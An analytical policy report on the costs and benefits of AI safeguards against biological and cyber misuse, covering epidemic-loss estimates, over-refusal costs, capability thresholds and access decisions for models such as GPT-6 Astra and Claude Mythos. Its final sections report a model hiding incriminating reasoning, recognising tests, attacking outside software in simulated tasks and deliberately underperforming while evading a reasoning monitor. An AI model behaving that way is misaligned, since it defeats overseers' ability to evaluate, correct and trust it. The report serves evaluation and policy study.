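GovAI compares several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills on average. Most lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore seems to come from epidemics that large, which have few historical examples.

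GovAI gave its reviewers a simplified example, in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is 1.045 million deaths (GovAI wrote 1.4 million), and 96% of it comes from the largest epidemics. If those killed 100 million people instead of 10 million, the average would rise to about 10 million, but the median wouldn't change.

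A median describes a typical epidemic, and a mistake about the extremes can't distort it. But a government that wants to compare total losses with total costs needs the average, because the largest epidemics cause most of the deaths. GovAI's estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a compromise between the two, since its 90% range stops at 10 million. The forecasters it consulted thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical record of natural ones implies.

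RAND Europe assumes a 1% yearly chance, rising over time, of a human-caused event on the scale of COVID-19, which would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. At a cost of €20 trillion, a 1% chance means an expected loss of €200 billion a year. GovAI's baseline of 2,000 deaths a year equates to a loss of only $17.5 billion worldwide, or about $1 billion for the EU. Part of the gap arises because GovAI counts only deaths caused by lone attackers.

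The 1% figure is also open to question. RAND Europe bases it on a 1.5% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, but that estimate was for epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while COVID-19 caused about 20 million. The median in the institute's second survey was only 0.3%.

RAND Europe calculates how far each assumption could change before mandatory screening stopped paying for itself in 2036:

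- the yearly chance of a large event falls below 0.06%;
- the cost of such an event to the EU falls below €1 trillion;
- fewer than 20% of orders comply;
- more than 11% of research stops or leaves the EU.

Each of these margins comes from changing one assumption and keeping the others, but several could be wrong at once. If the chance were 0.3%, the benefits would still be about twice the costs. If the average event also did only an eighth of COVID-19's damage, in line with GovAI's figure of 2.5 million deaths, the costs would exceed the benefits. The costs also exceed the benefits in about 7% of RAND Europe's own simulations.

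Even if RAND Europe is right, Europeans will probably never see the benefit. Preventing €4.1 billion of harm a year equals preventing one €20 trillion disaster about every 5,000 years. Over a decade, the EU would spend €6.6 billion for roughly a one-in-500 chance of preventing such a disaster. This spending can be worthwhile, as insurance often is, but a government will find it hard to defend after ten years without such a disaster.

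### What refusals and withheld models cost

Restrictions on AI can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new vaccine would save 10,000 people a year, and a model's refusals delay it by one week. About 190 more people would die, a loss of $1.7 billion. That is almost as much as the benefit of cutting GovAI's baseline risk by 10% for a year.

Most refusals do far less damage, because the user rephrases the question, asks a colleague or tries another model. A refusal rate on a test therefore doesn't measure the damage, which depends on how many legitimate researchers the model refuses to help and what they do next.

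One way to estimate this is to adapt RAND Europe's method for lost DNA orders, which puts a price on each way researchers respond when they can't get an order filled (make the DNA themselves, find another supplier, move abroad or give up). To use invented figures for AI, suppose a model wrongly refuses 10,000 biology requests a day. If each refusal wastes 15 minutes of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, the loss is about $55 million a year. If one refusal in 1,000 also ends a project worth $100,000, that adds $365 million a year. As with epidemics, the rare large losses matter most, so evaluators would have to find out what happened after refusals as well as count them.

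Biological research is so valuable that losing even a small share of it could outweigh the benefit of restricting AI. RAND Europe uses an estimate that the research is worth 50 to 300 times as much to humanity as it costs. Suppose the world spends $250 billion a year on it, and a restriction removes all of the $105 billion in added harm. If the restriction also prevented 1% of the research, the loss would be at least $125 billion, more than the gain. If it prevented 0.1%, the loss would be between $12.5 billion and $75 billion, and the restriction would be worth having. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers probably give up their least promising projects first.

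Withholding a model can also hurt defenders in cybersecurity. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, modest improvements in defence would cancel the roughly $156 million a year in damage that the AI of late 2025 adds. If defenders needed a model to make those improvements, withholding it could cost up to that amount each year in this scenario alone. Withholding it would also keep it from attackers, so the net effect depends on who would have used the model and how soon a similar one will be available to everyone.

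GovAI concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards to seatbelts, which made driving safer without a ban on cars. The comparison is fair if safeguards can distinguish dangerous requests from legitimate ones. If they can't, they will also block much of the useful research.

### When a trial is worth paying for

Better measurement is valuable when it could change a decision. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that costs $500 million a year. The safeguard would prevent $2 billion of harm a year if AI gives novices real help in the laboratory, and $100 million if it doesn't. The government thinks there is a 30% chance that AI gives real help.

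Without more evidence, the safeguard's expected benefit is 0.3 × $2 billion + 0.7 × $100 million, or $670 million. The government should adopt it, for an expected gain of $170 million a year. But there is a 70% chance that the safeguard would waste $400 million a year, and a trial could show whether it would.

The table compares three trials. For simplicity, none of them ever finds help that isn't real.

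| Chance that the trial detects real help | Expected benefit of the safeguard if the trial finds nothing | Decision if the trial finds nothing | Value of the trial per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | $509 million | Adopt anyway | $0 |
| 90% | $178 million | Don't adopt | $235 million |
| 100% | $100 million | Don't adopt | $280 million |

The first row matches Active Site's $1.9 million trial, if real help means doubling the odds of success. Such a trial would be worthless for this decision, because the government would adopt the safeguard whatever the result. A 90% chance of detecting real help would require about 700 participants. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial that size would cost about $9 million, far less than the $235 million a year it would be worth.

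The trial's value also depends on the government's other options. If the safeguard cost only $50 million a year, it would be worth adopting even if AI gave no real help, so no trial could change the decision. Models improve quickly, so a result may be valid for only a year or two. If the government can drop the safeguard later, it should adopt it while the trial runs, because waiting a year would forgo an expected $170 million.

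Writers at IFP, which helped fund the Active Site trial, would bet that it was "more likely than not" the last such trial to find no substantial help from AI. Another trial would be of little value to someone who is nearly certain of this, but of much more value to someone who puts the chance near 50%, as long as the result could change the decision.

Some uncertain inputs are more worth studying than others. Research may not be able to settle GovAI's weakest inputs, such as attackers' motivation. In RAND Europe's model, the benefits are most sensitive to the share of orders that comply with the rules. Inspectors can measure that share using test orders, so money would be much better spent on measuring it than on another estimate of how often pandemics occur.

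### Precaution and its limits

A risk should count even when its size is uncertain. If someone gives GovAI's $105 billion estimate only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the $3.5 billion estimate based on the lower attempt rate, the expected harm is still about $14 billion a year, four times the lower figure. The case for acting early is even stronger when a mistake can't be undone. A company can't recall an open-weight model, so releasing one by mistake is harder to correct than an overcautious safeguard, which the company can loosen a month later.

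But the same reasoning can justify almost anything. Suppose someone claims that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. With 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year, a loss valued at $70 billion. Nobody could test the claim, yet the expected loss would outweigh most of the measured harms that governments deal with. Precaution is also no guide to which way to err when both choices can lead to deaths, as they can when a model helps to develop vaccines.

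A more modest use of the numbers is to check whether a decision would still hold if the most doubtful inputs changed. RAND Europe's researchers reran their simulation with new random draws, and the three policies kept the same ranking by net benefit, although this doesn't test the model's assumptions. A cheap measure such as AI-assisted customer checks can be worthwhile even if the true risk is far below the central estimate. Withholding a widely useful model needs much stronger evidence, because estimates of both the harm prevented and the research delayed could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

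## How test results decide safeguards and access

Many AI developers decide in advance what they will do if a model has a dangerous capability. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level on its scale of cyber capability, and released the model but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group. The same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon, so the model stayed below the company's upper threshold. Both companies relied heavily on expert judgement because many of the tests had become too easy for their models.

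### The if-then rule

Suppose the maker of the lock app promises to sell it only to licensed locksmiths once it can open half the locks in a test set. This is an if-then rule, in which a test result at a capability threshold triggers a safeguard. The promise is useful because the maker made it before knowing how much money the app would earn. But the maker chose the locks, runs the test and can rewrite the promise.

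Developers' safety frameworks contain rules of this kind. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Company's judgement, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: High | Give novices meaningful help to create known severe threats | Astra treated as High |
| OpenAI, biology: Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without a person | Not reached |
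| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal | Reached by Astra |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help to make existing types of chemical or biological weapon | Treated as reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one | Not reached |

The thresholds are written in words, so the companies also have to choose test scores that indicate whether a model has reached them. For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI based these scores on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult. Astra scored below them on all four current tests.

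Companies don't run every test on every model. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. Anthropic similarly noted that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Relying on a stronger model's assessment saves time for harder cases, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the weaker model.

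### From cyber results to limited access

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

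Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but partly from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours.

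Whether this meets the threshold depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI describes full attacks on two targets. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges Irregular gave it on real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest and none against a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used those results to argue for the lower rating, but it chose the higher one. AISI later found that Astra could take over the Zero Energy network when given only a goal, which supports that choice, although nobody was defending the network.

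A Critical rating did not prevent the release. It meant that OpenAI needed safeguards during development as well as afterwards, and the company's leadership decided, on the advice of an internal safety group, that the safeguards were sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), advanced cyber work would initially be open only to a small group of testers. Verified defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The share of tasks that Astra completes depends strongly on the level of access:

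| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack with the owner's permission | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Find, analyse and repair flaws | not stated | 100% |
| Separate test of advanced cyber requests | not stated | 3.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol shows almost the same increase in the first row, from 5% to 90%. On these tasks, users' level of access affects what they can do far more than which of the two models they use.

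Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly slow, pause or stop work unrelated to cybersecurity, including long tasks by agents. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, but this safeguard has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

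### Anthropic's two thresholds for biology and chemistry

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, after the inconclusive tests described in Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The evidence was stronger for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. An online summary of its system card, from April 2026, says in *Section 2* that the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, because it could give specific, usable information that might help even experts.

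According to a risk report Anthropic published in early 2026, the ASL-3 safeguards include automatic filters on the model's answers, later review of conversations, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model.

CB-2 has been harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

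Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 shortly before the June decision. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The June decision would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording, because a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers comes much closer to the old description than to the new one. Anthropic nevertheless calls the change a clarification.

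Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which assesses the public evidence, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, and outsiders can rarely repeat the human evaluations.

Companies can also restrict a model when no threshold requires it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it for defensive cybersecurity. According to *Section 1* of the online summary, Anthropic did this because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because its scaling policy required it.

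### When a company cannot rule a capability out

A company can wait for evidence that a model has a dangerous capability before adding safeguards, or it can add them unless there is good evidence that the model lacks the capability. Developers call the second rule "cannot rule out". If a test is inconclusive, the second rule requires the safeguards and the first does not.

In biology, for example, OpenAI compares Astra's scores on four tests with what good human experts achieve. It also calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct, because a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it correctly.

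| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the threshold on three tests, but it passed the tacit knowledge test only because refusals counted as correct. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, and says further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. That qualification is reasonable because the Active Site trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

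The precaution is sensible when unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than missing ones. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 20 times as much damage as protecting a harmless one, a company should add safeguards once it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%, rather than wait until danger is more likely than not.

But once tests saturate, as OpenAI believes two of these four may have, "cannot rule out" applies to every new model. Developers then have to assess whether a model has reached the next threshold, where tests are fewer and harder to interpret. According to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), benchmarks alone could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the next level, so the company relied on expert judgement and surveys of its own staff.

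At that point a company may apply a different standard of proof without saying so. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it doubted that the model was below the lower threshold. A year later, it had doubts about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but treated Mythos 5 as below it. Both decisions may be right, since the safeguards for novel weapons would presumably cost more and the evidence was different. But someone who read only the first decision would have predicted the second one wrongly. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision on that model but thought the process was breaking down and was not on track to get Opus 5 right.

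### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to vetted hospitals. A risk threshold would instead limit expected harm, for example by requiring that a model add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. It would reflect safeguards, the number of users and the state of defences, and would let a government compare AI with other dangers.

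But nobody can measure the risk well enough. GovAI's AI scenario would exceed the limit in this example ninefold, or stay well within it if the lower attempt rate in the report's appendix is right. No test of an AI model could show which rate is right, and a company that wanted to release the model would have a strong reason to prefer the lower one. Outsiders can at least check a test score.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using both risk and capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out what level of capability would exceed that limit and bases day-to-day decisions on that level. In GovAI's model, a gain of 10 percentage points in the laboratory success rate of science graduates adds about 0.3 points to the yearly risk, so a limit of 0.1 points would correspond to a gain of about three percentage points.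 Detecting a rise in success from 1% to 4% with 90% power would take more than 500 people in each group, compared with about 77 in the Active Site trial. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a strict limit on risk may require a test that nobody has run.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied less on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on regular reports about the overall risk from its models. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain. A capability threshold could not have reflected this information, since the incidents did not make the models more capable. But readers can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, so they can't judge whether the risk is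 acceptable.

### What restricted access can achieve

Limiting access to a model should prevent some misuse, for instance by people who give up when the model refuses. It will delay other misuse until an open-weight model can do the same work. It also gives defenders time to repair their systems, which helps only if they use that time.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose attackers who can freely use a new model carry out 100 successful attacks a month. Restricting access prevents 80 of those attacks each month until an open-weight model catches up six months later. Defenders who have a suitable model need six months to repair enough flaws to halve the number of attacks.

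| Access and response | Months 1–6 | Months 7–24 | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all, defenders do nothing | 600 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Restricted, defenders do nothing | 120 | 1,800 | 1,920 |
| Open to all, defenders start at once | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Restricted, defenders wait for the open-weight model | 120 | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| Restricted, defenders have early access | 120 | 900 | 1,020 |

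The restriction prevents 480 attacks, and the repairs prevent 900. If defenders made the repairs only when the model was open to everyone, opening it would be better than restricting it. The table is also based on the assumption that attackers who can't use the model give up. If they all waited six months and then attacked, the restriction without repairs would prevent no attacks.

The figure of 80 attacks out of 100 depends on how well the safeguards hold. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI therefore adds filters that don't rely on the model's refusals, and can suspend users who keep trying. In biology, it argues that an attacker would need tailored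 help at many steps, so a single answer that gets past the safeguards matters less. This is plausible for novices, but an expert might need only one answer.

People can also gain access by using stolen accounts. OpenAI lists this as a threat and requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security.

Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests of biology safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. At these rates, a company that receives 1,000 harmless biology requests for every harmful one would refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. The real figure may be lower, because a test like this probably contains more borderline requests than ordinary use does.

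In biology, defenders can't install a patch, so gaining time helps only if governments and companies use it for measures such as DNA synthesis screening or faster vaccine production.

### How to find out whether it works

A company that restricts a model can count refusals and banned accounts, but neither number measures how many attacks the restrictions prevented. A banned user may have been harmless, or may have switched to another model. Companies could learn more by sharing information about serious cases, so that they could recognise people banned elsewhere, though this raises privacy concerns.

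The benefit to defenders is easier to measure. For each serious flaw that an early user finds with the model, someone could record when the software's developer released a patch and what share of the software's users had installed it by the time an open-weight model could find the same flaw. If most users had not installed the patch by then, the head start achieved little.

Researchers could also compare software whose maintainers had early access with similar software whose maintainers did not. Fewer successful attacks on the first group would suggest that early access helps. But large companies with good security teams are likely to get access first, and they would have had fewer successful attacks anyway, which would bias the comparison. A programme with more applicants than places could avoid this bias by choosing among qualified applicants at random.

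Safeguards need repeated testing by people who try to defeat them. OpenAI spent at least 200,000 hours of high-end chip time, or the equivalent, on one part of its automated search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards, and repaired the weaknesses it found. Outsiders would find it more useful to know how much time and money a skilled tester needs to find a reusable weakness, measured in the same way for each release. If those amounts fell, or open-weight models caught up faster than expected, a company would know that its restriction was providing a shorter delay.

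### What governments do with the results

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, test models but don't license them, and they advise their governments. AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI included the findings in the model's system card. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so an institute that found a serious problem could warn its government and the public but could not itself stop a release.

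The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computation is a poor measure of danger, but a regulator knows it before anyone has tested the model. The developer of a model presumed to pose systemic risk is legally required to test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An accompanying voluntary code of practice has developers define levels of risk by what a model can do, and lets them add estimates of the risk itself.

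California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When developers release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.

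These laws mostly make companies write down their own rules and report whether they followed them. None sets a test score above which a company may not release a model. Because tests saturate quickly, this approach is probably better than fixing a score in law, but it lets each company choose its own threshold. A regulator could object if a company lowered its standards, provided the published framework was specific enough to show the change.

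### Can the tests be trusted?

Developers run most of the tests that their own releases depend on, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to read an unclear result favourably. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though this meant delays and extra costs. That is only weak evidence against such bias, because a reputation for having the most capable model also attracts customers. Using outside testers is better, but they depend on the developer for access. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long cyber runs, which would make it harder for testers to see what the model was doing.

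Outside testers also get little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. AISI could not complete its planned agentic tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. Developers reply that a long wait would keep useful models from the people who need them, and that testing continues after release. Staged access strengthens this argument, because testers can keep working while only a small group has the most dangerous functions. But staged access doesn't reduce risks inside the company, where staff may use a model for weeks before outsiders see it.

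Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. In AISI's tests, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated cyber tasks with no stated rule on internet use. Astra often identified the task as a possible simulation, so AISI couldn't tell whether it would do the same to a real target.

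Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, because it still shows what it can do as long as it tries. The danger is that it may deliberately do badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Evaluators can look for scores below those of weaker models, or briefly train a model on similar tasks to bring out abilities it isn't showing. Neither method is certain to work, which is another reason to apply safeguards when a test can't rule out a capability.

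Finally, companies withhold part of the evidence. OpenAI published only a summary of its report on Astra's safeguards and didn't name the browser or the operating system the model had broken into. It had good reasons, since the full details could help attackers and the affected software may still be vulnerable. But an outside reviewer such as MCNAIR can judge only what is public. OpenAI showed its biological threat scenarios to selected third parties, which helps only if they are free to disagree openly. A reviewer who has read the full report could publish a short statement saying whether the evidence supports the company's decision, without revealing anything an attacker could use.
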